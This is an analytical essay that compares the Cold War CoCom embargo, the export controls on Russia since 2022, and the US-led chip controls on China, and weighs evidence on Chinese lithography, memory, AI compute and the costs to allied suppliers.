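If a country could obtain 100 useful technologies under free trade and would use 30 percent of them, an embargo that blocks a quarter of the 100 lowers the number it uses from 30 to 22.5. For a country that would use 80 percent, the same embargo lowers the number from 80 to 60. The first country loses less because it would not have used most of the technologies the West withheld.

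An embargo may also reduce the share that a country can use. The methods the Bucy panel ranked as best for passing on technology all involve teachers, but a stolen machine comes without them. If the share in the example falls from 30 to 20 percent, the gain drops to 15, half of what free trade would have brought. Poor absorption would then be partly an effect of the embargo. This probably happened to some extent, but the cases of the valves and photocopiers suggest it was not the main problem, because Soviet managers had trouble even when the supplier was willing to help.

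The absorption explanation is least convincing for the armed forces, which were CoCom's real target. They got priority for money, equipment and the best engineers, and Lind and Mastanduno consider them reasonably capable of innovation. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* goes further, claiming that the Soviet military could turn a new technology into a working weapon in half the time the Americans took. The paper was arguing for stricter controls and may well exaggerate. But Bucy's panel also believed that the Soviet Union had the skilled people and the industrial base to absorb what it learned, and the Leningrad shipyard clearly knew how to use its milling machines.

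CoCom probably did little to hold back the Soviet economy but delayed some weapons, by an amount nobody knows. Commentators disagree about whether to call this a success. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno say that CoCom clearly failed if its aim was to keep the Soviet Union from being a military equal, but that the result is less clear if its aim was to preserve a Western lead in advanced weapons. Kilcrease rates the controls as mixed, which seems about right, although that rating reflects uncertain evidence more than the size of the effect.

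### Why China may be a harder target

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom for the controls on China. Control lists that start short tend to grow, which makes them harder to enforce. The target finds ways to get much of what it wants. And the controls cause quarrels among allies, even under favourable conditions.

Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse this time. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10 percent of the CoCom countries' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Most CoCom members also belonged to an alliance against the Soviet Union, and no similar alliance exists against China. No committee now exists where suppliers agree on one list and apply it at the same time, so Chinese firms have been able to stock up after the United States announces controls and before other countries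 match them. The two still advise against reviving CoCom, because a formal body would force countries to choose between Washington and Beijing.

The difference they stress most is that China absorbs foreign technology better than the Soviet Union did. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have repeatedly taken foreign technology and improved on it. China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries. A smuggled machine or stolen design is therefore likely to help China more than it helped the Soviet Union.

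This argument is sound for leaks, but a country that uses foreign technology well also loses more when an embargo works. In the example above, the country that used 80 percent of its foreign technology lost the most. China should likewise lose more than the Soviet Union did if a technology really stays out of its reach, because Chinese firms would have made good use of it. The effect then depends on how long those firms need to develop a replacement, and China is also far better at that than the Soviet Union was.

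China has fewer suppliers to turn to than the Soviet Union did. Kilcrease notes that the United States dominated only a handful of the technologies worth controlling in the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno accept that advanced chip technology is concentrated among the United States and its closest partners. CoCom's record is therefore a reasonable guide to embargoes on goods that many firms make, but a weaker guide to controls on a machine that only ASML sells.

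### Russia since 2022

Allies agreed more closely on the controls that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine than CoCom members usually had. The United States, the EU and the G7 often issued matching rules at the same time. They restricted many ordinary goods with possible military uses and banned nearly all sales to the Russian military except food and medicine. Allies even accepted American rules on foreign-made goods, as long as those rules did not apply in their own territory. By Kilcrease's count, the United States put 1,070 entities on the Entity List for supporting the Russian campaign.

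Kilcrease still rates the controls a failure. They were supposed to deny Russia the technology it needed to keep fighting, but Russian weapons used in Ukraine continued to contain Western chips. Some of these were common parts that anyone could sell to Russia before the war. The chips pass through several layers of distributors, so the manufacturer often doesn't know where they end up. The EU now requires contracts to forbid resale to Russia, but this is hard to enforce against companies that buy from the original customer.

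China is the biggest gap, because it sells Russia its own chips and American chips that enter China legally also reach Russia. The United States has put 164 Chinese entities on the Entity List for helping Russia evade the controls, and 296 on the Treasury's main sanctions list, but it has avoided broader measures against China. In effect, China mostly refrains from sending weapons, and the United States tolerates much of the trade in parts. Enforcement has also slackened. From the start of the second Trump administration to the end of 2025, the United States added only five entities to the Entity List in connection with Russia.

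Western chips in a wrecked Russian missile prove that some chips get past the controls, but they don't show how much the controls have reduced Russian production. Investigators can only examine weapons that Russia managed to build. If a chip shortage had stopped Russia from finishing half of its planned missiles, the other half would still contain Western chips.

Specialised goods are harder to reroute than oil. Countries that joined the EU embargo and the G7 price cap cut their seaborne imports of Russian crude by about 91 percent over the following year, but Russia's sales to other buyers rose by nearly as much. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) therefore assumes that only 5 to 10 percent of a restriction's potential effect on crude remains after rerouting. For machinery and specialised inputs, including goods with military uses, it assumes 50 to 80 percent. If that is right,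 the technology controls reduced Russia's supply by a much larger share than the oil measures reduced its sales, but the higher range was not measured from Russian imports.

### Would a standard of raised cost rescue the Russian case?

Kilcrease judges the Cold War controls and the controls on Russia by somewhat different tests. Kilcrease's test for the Cold War controls is whether they raised the cost of getting technology or otherwise slowed the Soviet Union down. The test for the later controls is whether they stopped Russia getting what it needed for the war. The controls on Russia would probably do better by the first test, which is easier to meet. A buyer who goes through several middlemen has to pay all of them and cannot easily return faulty parts. A factory that can't get the chip a weapon was designed for has to use a worse one or redesign the weapon.

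The military effect depends on how much of a weapon's cost the scarce parts make up. Let s be their share of the original cost, m the factor by which their price rises, and g the fraction that work. Then

new cost of a weapon = old cost × (1 − s + s × m / g)

Suppose a missile costs $1 million, a tenth of which goes on chips, and an army has $1 billion to spend on missiles. Without controls it buys 1,000. If chips double in price, each missile costs $1.1 million and the army can afford 909. If a fifth of the chips are also faulty, the cost rises to $1.15 million and the number falls to 870. The figures are invented, but they show that even a steep rise in the price of chips may reduce the supply of weapons only modestly.

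The government can also pay another $150 million and get all 1,000 missiles. The controls have then reduced spending on something else but haven't denied the army anything. Russia was well placed to do this because it kept selling oil. A complete lack of one chip would be much more serious, since no amount of money would finish the missile, but the coalition never had the kind of chokepoint needed to cause one.

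A standard of raised cost would therefore probably change the verdict on Russia from failure to mixed, the same as CoCom's. That change wouldn't mean much by itself, because almost any control that forces a buyer to use a smuggler would meet the standard. A fairer test would set a minimum effect in advance, such as a fifth fewer missiles than forecast within a year.

Timing is another reason to judge the controls on Russia more strictly than CoCom. CoCom lasted for decades, so even a short delay to each new generation of weapons could be useful. Ukraine needed Russian forces at the front to run short during the war. If the controls have cut Russian missile production by 13 percent, as in the example, they have spared Ukraine some attacks but fallen far short of denying Russia the means to continue the war.

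## What the chip controls have done to China's capability

Russia could get most of the chips it wanted because many companies make them and many middlemen sell them. But only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government does not let it sell any to China, so if technology denial works anywhere, it should work here. The effect should be weaker on China's chips than on its access to the machines, weaker still on its computing power, and weakest on its AI models, because China can find ways to make up for the loss at each step. The evidence up to December 2026 mostly fits that expectation.

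### Machines

No Chinese factory prints chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A guarded laboratory in Shenzhen has had a prototype that produces EUV light since early 2025, but the machine had not exposed a wafer by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Huawei reportedly coordinates more than 3,000 researchers on the programme. The Chinese government wants chips from the machine by 2028, but people who spoke to Reuters thought 2030 was more realistic.

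One obstacle is the brightness of the light. The coating on a wafer needs a fixed dose of energy, so

exposure time = dose × area / power reaching the wafer

ASML's production machines have light sources of roughly 600 watts, while a team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt source in October 2026, with a claimed 90 percent Chinese content. If the machines were otherwise equal, a wafer that takes 15 seconds to expose at 600 watts would take 90 seconds at 100 watts and ten minutes at 15. Langdao Silex is three to five years from mass production, and the light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

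*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. A Chinese DUV machine attracted attention a few years ago, but Ahn has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. That is a good reason to discount such announcements, although experts in a competing industry can also underestimate a rival.

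These dates allow a rough estimate of the delay, whereas most figures in this debate estimate the lead. Without the Dutch refusal, SMIC would have received an EUV machine in 2019. If it had needed three years (a guess) to make saleable chips, the first Chinese EUV chips would have appeared in 2022. If a domestic machine first makes chips between 2028 and 2030, the delay would be six to eight years, or longer if the sceptics are right.

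China bought many DUV machines while it could, and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML machines already installed there produce all of China's advanced chips. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment reached a record $49.5 billion in 2024. China accounted for 41 percent of ASML's system sales that year, 33 percent in 2025 and about 20 percent in 2026. The decline could mean that the controls have begun to limit sales, but it could also reflect China's earlier stockpiling.

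The stockpiled machines are still a weak point because they need parts and repairs. The MATCH Act would ban servicing at five leading Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. Chinese factories have prepared for this by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

China has also begun building its own immersion DUV machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from two older lithography firms. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML typically installs roughly 130 immersion systems a year. The first Chinese machines will go to factories for testing. Many of their critical parts come from Japan, so a new Japanese rule could delay them.

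The quality of these machines is largely unknown. ASML's best immersion model handles 330 wafers an hour and aligns each layer to within 2.5 nanometres, a precision that matters a great deal when a factory splits one layer across several exposures. Aishengna has released no comparable figures. A related Chinese machine, in trials at SMIC since September 2025, has been compared to a model ASML introduced in 2008.

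Chinese toolmakers have done much better outside lithography. Tom's Hardware gives these figures from China's semiconductor industry association:

| Equipment | Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese factories' purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | More than 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |
| All equipment | 35%, up from about 10% three years earlier |

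The total of 35 percent beat Beijing's target of 30 percent. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, became the fifth-largest in the world, ahead of the American firm KLA. But in March 2026 several leaders of the Chinese chip industry, including the head of Naura, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They wanted the state to consolidate it, which gave them a reason to stress its weaknesses. Even so, the 35 percent overstates how far China has freed itself from foreign suppliers, because a factory with Chinese etching machines cannot make a chip without a lithography machine.

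### Chips and memory

SMIC has advanced beyond the 7-nanometre generation without EUV. Its newer N+3 process, which makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor, also depends on ASML's DUV machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that commentators described Huawei as "crippled" or "decimated" after the first Trump administration's sanctions, but those descriptions were clearly premature.

It is harder to find out how many of SMIC's advanced chips work. The company does not publish its yields, though *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports of equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields. Such reports are plausible because extra exposures multiply the chances of a defect. If each exposure leaves a fraction r of the chips intact, then after n exposures

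yield = rⁿ

With r at 99.5 percent, 30 exposures give a yield of 86 percent. If the lack of EUV means 90 exposures are needed, the yield falls to 64 percent. Each wafer also takes three times as long on the lithography machines, so the same machines process a third as many wafers. Together, these effects cut the output of good chips to about a quarter. These invented numbers illustrate how a factory can master an advanced process and still produce little.

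Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of its Ascend 960 AI chip forward by nine months and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. This suggests that manufacturing limits Huawei more than chip design does. The controls are not the only cause of the shortage, because Beijing has also increased demand for Huawei's chips by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's.

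Some of Huawei's output relied on silicon from TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend processors, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for a million processors. Anyone who counts those processors as Chinese production will overestimate what SMIC can do and underestimate how much Huawei gained from a failure of enforcement.

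Market share is an even less reliable guide, because the domestic share can rise either when China succeeds in replacing foreign chips with its own or when the controls succeed in denying it computing power. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports that those two companies are set to dominate the country's AI servers. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But suppose Chinese companies used to buy 100 units of computing power a year, 10 of them Chinese, and now buy 20, 18 of them Chinese. The domestic share has risen from 10 to 90 percent, while total purchases have fallen by four fifths.

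High-bandwidth memory may limit China more than processors do. Wccftech's *China's largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* calls it the biggest bottleneck in Huawei's production and says that Huawei has relied on Samsung memory it stockpiled before the controls. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company was making this memory in volume in late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping some from a source it did not name.

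Where the memory comes from affects how the controls should be judged. If it comes from an old stockpile, the shortage will get worse. If it was smuggled, that would suggest that enforcement is failing. If it comes from an undisclosed Chinese factory, that would mean the controls on memory have begun to lose their purpose.

Digital Today reports that CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, aims to mass-produce HBM3, the fourth generation of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026 and plans to devote 60,000 wafers a month to it, a fifth of its capacity. Its Korean rivals are already two generations ahead. The memory chips are only one of three difficult parts, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* The others are the base chip, which routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that holds the stack together.

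In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed CXMT's delays to technical barriers and to requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Beijing is partly responsible for the second cause. A factory that has to use unproven domestic machines may start later than one that can choose, so the push for self-sufficiency can worsen a shortage in the short run. The export controls' share of that delay depends on whether Beijing would have imposed the requirements without them.

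In ordinary memory, by contrast, CXMT's capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. That growth would be a bad failure for a policy of economic warfare, but it is not one for a strategic embargo on AI chips as long as CXMT cannot turn the capacity into high-bandwidth memory.

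### Computing power and AI models

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. China's share of the world's new computing power therefore depends mainly on how many foreign chips its companies can buy, smuggle or rent. Legal purchases have contributed little lately because exports of Nvidia's H200 stayed minimal for months after the US government allowed them, and Nvidia has now ended them.

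Smuggling has contributed much more, but nobody knows how much. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be 11 to 59 percent of the country's total computing power, which ChinaTalk puts at 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The known cases don't narrow the range. CSIS describes one in which Singapore charged three men over $390 million worth of servers that ended up in Malaysia, and points out that such cases came to light by chance. Chips are easier to smuggle than lithography machines because they are small and companies make them by the million, while the machines are heavy and need specialists to install them.

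The gap is smallest in AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched leading American models, and Kyle Chan later testified that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind. Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, so Chinese developers have evidently found ways to do without the best hardware.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) point out in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that DeepSeek trained R1 and its predecessor on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the American rules at the time. Washington restricted H800 exports to China in October 2023, but chips bought earlier keep working for years. R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rules were too loose to stop China from developing a strong model, but only weak evidence of how well the stricter 2023 rules work.

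Distillation is another way to save computing power. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, which spares it much of the trial and error that the stronger model's owner has already done. Chip controls do not prevent this, because only text has to cross the border.

How much of the catching-up is due to distillation is a matter of dividing up a product. If distillation makes each chip d times as productive and other improvements make it m times as productive, then

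distillation's share = ln(d) / ln(d × m)

If a developer with a quarter of its rival's chips draws level because distillation multiplies what it gets from them by 1.6 and better methods multiply it by 2.5, distillation accounts for about a third of the catching-up. Outsiders would need the developers' training records to find the real values, so any confident percentage is a guess. The share matters because a company that depends on distillation would fall back if American companies managed to stop it from using their models, while one that depends on its own methods would not.

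Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. The controls may therefore have limited the use of Chinese AI more than its quality, but good data on this are scarce.

### The Joint Research Centre's trade study

Bonnet and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provide the most careful evidence on trade. They followed monthly exports by the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia in 32 chip-related customs categories from January 2017 to August 2024. They examined four rounds of American rules, which took effect in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023, but left out rules that named particular companies, such as Huawei.

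Their method compares China with other destinations and controlled goods with uncontrolled ones:

effect = (growth of controlled goods to China − growth of the same goods to other countries) − (growth of uncontrolled goods to China − growth of the same goods to other countries)

Suppose exports of a controlled machine grow by 60 percent to China and 10 percent elsewhere, while exports of an uncontrolled one grow by 20 percent to China and 5 percent elsewhere. The gap between China and elsewhere is 50 percentage points for the controlled machine and 15 for the uncontrolled one, so the effect is the difference, 35 percentage points. The actual estimates use a logarithmic scale, on which a coefficient β means a change of 100 × (e^β − 1) percent. For equipment from outside the United States, β is 0.508, which gives the 66 percent rise.

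| Exporter | Controlled equipment to China | Controlled chips to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | Down 22% to 36% |
| EU | Up 139% | No significant change |
| Japan | Up 65% | Down 16%, weakly significant |
| Singapore | Up 94% | Up 37% |
| Taiwan | Down 38% | Down 26% |

Chinese purchases of equipment from outside the United States rose to about $11.45 billion above the annual average before the rules. The increase was larger after the November 2023 rules than after those of October 2022, and it took about eight months to build up. Chinese buyers probably hurried to order before the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own rules. If so, part of the increase was stockpiling prompted by the American rules rather than a permanent change of supplier.

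The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. When Bonnet and colleagues controlled for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products, their estimate fell from 66 to 37 percent. Equipment exports to South-East Asia also rose, by roughly half as much as those to China, and some of those machines may have ended up in Chinese factories.

Taiwan is the exception, which matters because TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Its falling exports are consistent with the foreign direct product rule working as Washington intended. Combined chip exports from all non-American suppliers also fell eventually, by 23 to 36 percent in the eighth to tenth months after a rule. American controls seem to have reduced China's supply of foreign chips while encouraging it to buy foreign machines to make its own chips.

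China's share of world chip production rose by as much as 18 percentage points during 2023, after small dips that followed the American rules. Such a large jump in one year deserves some caution. Bonnet and colleagues link the increase to new factories that Beijing had supported for years. A chip factory takes a long time to build and equip, so much of the increase must have come from decisions made before October 2022. China also exported fewer of the controlled products, which suggests that the extra chips stayed in China.

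This is strong evidence that the controls did not shrink China's chip industry as a whole. It is weak evidence about the most advanced chips, because the customs categories combine machines of every generation and the production figures include chips for cars and washing machines. Bonnet and colleagues say that judging the technological frontier would require data on production by generation and on individual companies.

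The data also end in August 2024, before Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, and they exclude smuggled goods. Both gaps concern the AI chips Washington cares about most.

### Did the controls backfire?

One argument holds that the controls strengthened China's chip tool industry. A factory loses money whenever a machine stops or ruins wafers, so it prefers the supplier with the best record. Chinese toolmakers, like all new toolmakers, therefore had trouble finding customers, and without customers they could not learn how their machines failed in daily use. On this view, the controls cut off foreign suppliers and so gave Chinese toolmakers the buyers and experience that years of subsidies had not.

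CSIS makes a version of this argument, describing an all-out Chinese effort in response to the controls. It cites Huawei's Pura 70 phones, which contained 33 parts from Chinese suppliers and only five from abroad, and a Peking University transistor that could run 40 percent faster than TSMC's 3-nanometre devices. The phone is much better evidence, because factories have to make billions of transistors work together on one chip, and record-setting laboratory devices often never get that far.

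Defenders of the controls reply that the controls could hardly have caused China's push for self-sufficiency, because Beijing already wanted it. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that Xi's demand for technological self-reliance predates the semiconductor controls. The record supports this. China had set its 70 percent target for home-made chips by 2015, and its main state chip fund allocated about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a phase that began in 2019.

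But Chinese companies kept relying on foreign suppliers despite the government's plan. TSMC made Huawei's best chips until Washington stopped it in 2020, and Chinese factories kept buying foreign machines. About seven years after the 2015 target, Chinese toolmakers had only around 10 percent of the home market, but three years later they had 35 percent. CSIS adds that until recently Beijing put most of its money into manufacturing because it assumed that Western technology would remain available. The controls ended that assumption for both the government and the companies.

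This reply is strong, and the study by Liu and colleagues of the 2007 rule supports it too, since Chinese firms that lost access to American goods increased their research much more than similar firms that did not. The timing still doesn't show how much of the recent rise the controls caused. Earlier subsidies may have started to produce results at about the same time, and by the end of 2025 Beijing was requiring new factory capacity to use at least half domestic equipment.

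Jin and colleagues find a similar pattern in software. Around major American policy changes, Chinese developers made more copies of open-source AI projects to adapt for themselves. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 among American developers. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. This is an association, and new Chinese models or other events could have contributed. Beijing was also promoting open-source software before the controls, so the dispute about motives applies here too.

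Purchasing records from Chinese factories would help most in measuring how much the controls raised the domestic share of tools. Researchers could compare tools that the controls covered with similar tools that they did not. If, for example, the domestic share rose from 8 to 30 percent for controlled tools and from 15 to 33 percent for the others, the controls would explain only 4 points of the 22-point rise. But if Beijing reacted to the controls by subsidising every kind of tool, the comparison would understate their effect. Researchers would also need the companies' purchasing plans from before October 2022 and internal documents showing when and why Beijing adopted the 50 percent requirement.

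Another test would be what Chinese companies buy when they can choose freely. If a factory can get a foreign machine again and still orders the Chinese one, the shift to Chinese equipment is probably permanent. Free choices are hard to observe, though, because Beijing presses companies to avoid American chips.

For the controls to backfire, they must both speed up indigenisation and leave China more capable than it would have been with foreign machines. China may end up more capable in etching and deposition, where its suppliers are growing quickly. That has not happened in lithography, where China has a handful of untested DUV machines and would otherwise probably have had years of experience with EUV. The controls very likely sped up Chinese toolmaking, but so far they have reduced China's capability in advanced chips by more than the extra toolmaking effort has added.

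### Why the verdicts differ

Kilcrease rates the chip controls a success by narrow, short-term measures. The verdict fits the evidence on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, which China badly wants and still cannot make in volume. But the success may not last, since Kilcrease also holds as a principle that targets always adapt and that widespread adaptation can weaken American pressure in future.

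In the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Wessner wants the United States to combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in its own innovation. This conclusion is compatible with Kilcrease's much more favourable-sounding verdict, since a control could delay China by six years and still leave America without a lead in year ten.

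| Source | Verdict on the chip controls | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kilcrease | Success, in a narrow sense | Short-term limits on Chinese capability |
| Wessner | Delay without lasting leadership | America's long-term lead |
| CSIS | A brief setback for China | China's ability to innovate and make good substitutes |
| *Hard Then, Harder Now* | Doubtful | Whether allies can keep technology from a capable target for years |
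| FDD | The controls work | Access to advanced AI technology with military uses |
| Bonnet and colleagues | No large or lasting fall in output | China's total chip production |

FDD and CSIS disagree about more than which measure to use. CSIS thinks Chinese firms can achieve comparable results through new research or workarounds, with products that are "nearly as good". FDD wants to deny China advanced technology because China is bringing AI into its armed forces. If the substitutes are good enough for the armed forces, denial fails by FDD's own standard. There is too little public evidence on Chinese weapons to say whether the substitutes are good enough.

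Lind and Mastanduno's doubts in *Hard Then, Harder Now* are mostly about the future, since they expect China to absorb leaked technology well and the allies to quarrel. China's long delay in EUV is evidence that those doubts don't apply to every technology, because one supplier and one government have been enough to keep the machine out of the country. The doubts are much stronger for AI chips, because China may have smuggled in a large number of them.

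Three developments should soon help settle some of the dispute over machines. Tom's Hardware suggests watching whether a Chinese factory makes production wafers on an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, whether Aishengna delivers close to 20 machines in 2027, and whether the Shenzhen prototype exposes a wafer before 2028. The case that the controls will cause a short delay and eventually backfire will be much stronger if all three happen. If none does, people who say that China can soon replace what it cannot buy will have to explain why lithography is an exception.

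## What each standard asks allies to pay

The Dutch refusal to export EUV machines set China back by an estimated six to eight years in that technology, and a Dutch company lost the customer. Japanese and South Korean companies have also given up sales, or the freedom to equip their factories as they like, for a policy that Washington mostly designed. How much an ally should be willing to give up depends on whether the policy is supposed to end in a Chinese concession or to hold China back year after year.

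### Buying a concession

Suppose a coercive campaign would cost an ally $1 billion a year in lost profits. The ally expects it to last three years and sees a 30 percent chance that the target will give in at the end. Joining makes sense if

chance of success × value of the concession > annual cost × number of years

The total cost is $3 billion, so the concession must be worth more than $10 billion. That threshold is slightly too high if some targets yield early, because the ally can then resume sales. If the targets that yield do so after 18 months on average, the expected cost is 0.3 × $1.5 billion + 0.7 × $3 billion, or $2.55 billion, and the threshold falls to $8.5 billion.

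A concession won through export controls has to be worth at least as much to the ally as the controls cost it. A promise to stop harassing ships in a shared sea lane might be, but a promise to buy American soybeans would not.

If three years pass without a concession, the ally can't recover the $3 billion it has lost. If it then sees a 5 percent chance of success in a fourth year, continuing for that year makes sense only if the concession is worth more than $20 billion. Since sanctions seem less likely to work the longer they last, an ally in a failing campaign will usually reach a point where it should leave.

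### Buying a delay

Under the denial standard, allies bear the economic cost of controls every year without expecting a concession from the target. In return, the target is less capable each year than it would have been without the controls, though this benefit tends to shrink as the target finds substitutes.

Suppose again that the controls cost the ally $1 billion a year. They start out providing $2 billion of security a year, and this falls by $0.2 billion a year. After t years, in billions of dollars,

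annual benefit = 2 − 0.2t

The benefit equals the cost when t is 5. An ally that stops then has gained $2.5 billion overall. If it continues until year 10, when the benefit reaches zero, it loses all of that gain.

The ally will rarely get the whole benefit, because a weaker Chinese military also makes the United States and other countries safer. If the ally receives only 60 percent, it should stop when

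0.6 × (2 − 0.2t) = 1

The ally starts wanting to leave after 1.67 years, or about twenty months. For all the countries together, the controls are worth more than they cost until year 5, so the others want the ally to stay for another forty months. They would gain by paying it about $0.7 billion in total to cover its losses over that period, because they would get about $1.8 billion of security in return.

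These calculations assume the ally regains all its lost profits when it lifts the controls. In practice, some customers will stay with their new suppliers. If half of the $1 billion is permanently lost, stopping saves only $0.5 billion a year, and an ally with 60 percent of the benefit should continue for almost six years. The permanent loss is a reason to keep the controls, but a stronger reason to hesitate before joining them. An ally that received the full benefit would lose its entire $2.5 billion gain if the lost customers cost it $0.5 billion a year for five years after the controls end.

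An ally in a denial campaign therefore needs a new estimate each year of how much delay remains, and it often has to rely on American intelligence to get it. Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until April 2024, complained that year that the debate about chip controls was based on ideology instead of facts and numbers. Wennink had an obvious interest in selling machines, but a government that can't estimate the delay even roughly can't know whether it still justifies the sacrifice.

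### Missing suppliers and other people's bargains

Suppose three countries make a machine that the target needs. Two stop selling it, but the third has enough spare capacity to fill every order. The security benefit is zero, yet the two that stopped still lose $1 billion a year each, and the third gains part of what they lose. Because refusing to join is profitable, every supplier has a good reason to refuse until the others have joined.

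Coercion can still work when one ally doesn't take part. If three countries could each cost the target $3 billion by cutting off trade, and the target would give in to avoid losing $5 billion, two of them are enough, as long as the third offsets no more than $1 billion of the $6 billion loss.

Allies also have to worry that Washington will trade the controls away. Suppose it drops them after two years in exchange for Chinese purchases of American crops. An ally that received 60 percent of the security benefit will have roughly broken even by then. But if it has permanently lost the customers in the earlier example, it ends up about $2.3 billion worse off, while American farmers gain the crop sales.

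Recent American policy gives allies grounds for this worry. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal over minerals, and it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, none of which went to allies. A Dutch official could fairly ask why ASML should withhold the machines that make chips while the American government collects a charge on the chips. A defender of the policy could answer that a machine is more dangerous to sell because it makes new chips for many years, but that answer would be more persuasive if the United States had applied its own standard consistently.

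### What allies have accepted so far

The three governments have paid in different ways.

| Ally | What is at stake in China | What it accepted | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, about 20% of its revenue in 2026 | No EUV sales; licences for immersion DUV machines | Sales of less advanced machines; servicing |
| Japan | About 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2024 | Licences for 23 types of equipment | Sales of less advanced machines; servicing |
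| South Korea | Roughly 40% of Samsung's storage memory and of SK Hynix's working memory, made in Chinese plants | American permission to equip those plants; no sales of high-bandwidth memory to China | The plants |

Refusing to let ASML sell EUV machines to SMIC was the most valuable Dutch sacrifice and one of the least expensive. In 2019 ASML could build only a few dozen of these machines a year and had other customers waiting, so it could sell a machine meant for SMIC to someone else. The refusal delayed SMIC for a long time and cost the Netherlands very little in its first years, though it would have cost more later as ASML's capacity grew.

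The controls on immersion DUV machines had a clearer cost. In January 2024 ASML expected the latest Dutch and American rules to reduce its Chinese sales that year by 10 to 15 percent. Chinese factories then bought so many of the machines ASML could still sell that China's share of its business rose. ASML probably did lose the restricted sales, but the loss doesn't show in its total Chinese revenue. Some of the extra orders were stockpiling, so ASML may have collected future revenue early.

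The Dutch government has cared a great deal about who makes these decisions. In September 2024 it began to require its own licences for two older immersion models that American rules already restricted. This had little effect on which machines reached China, but ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, notes that the Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since 2023, although it criticised American restrictions that year.

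Japan took a similar course. Its licence requirement lets the government refuse exports of the most advanced machines and approve the rest. Tokyo Electron depended more on China than ASML does now, yet Japanese exports of controlled equipment to China rose after the American rules, according to trade data from the Joint Research Centre. So far, then, the controls have mostly limited Japan's growth in sales of the most advanced machines.

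The burden on South Korea is harder to measure in lost sales. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi. The October 2022 rules would have required licences for the American machines that these plants need. Washington first gave the companies a one-year exemption, then an open-ended authorisation in 2023. It revoked the authorisation from the end of 2025 and now approves shipments one year at a time. A memory plant that can't replace its machines falls behind within a few years, so billions of dollars of Korean investment depend on these approvals, and Washington can ask for something in return at each renewal.

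Korean companies did lose customers because of the controls on high-bandwidth memory. But memory makers had more orders from American chip designers than they could fill, which reduced the harm, much as the waiting list for EUV machines had for ASML.

None of the three governments is known to have received a payment from Washington for joining the controls. In 2024, Samsung won $4.7 billion in American subsidies and SK Hynix up to $458 million, but these were for building factories in Texas and Indiana. The subsidies also limited the companies' expansion in China, so they compensated for one restriction but added another. The exemptions for the Korean plants are closer to compensation for the controls, although they only spared the companies a loss that the United States would otherwise have caused.

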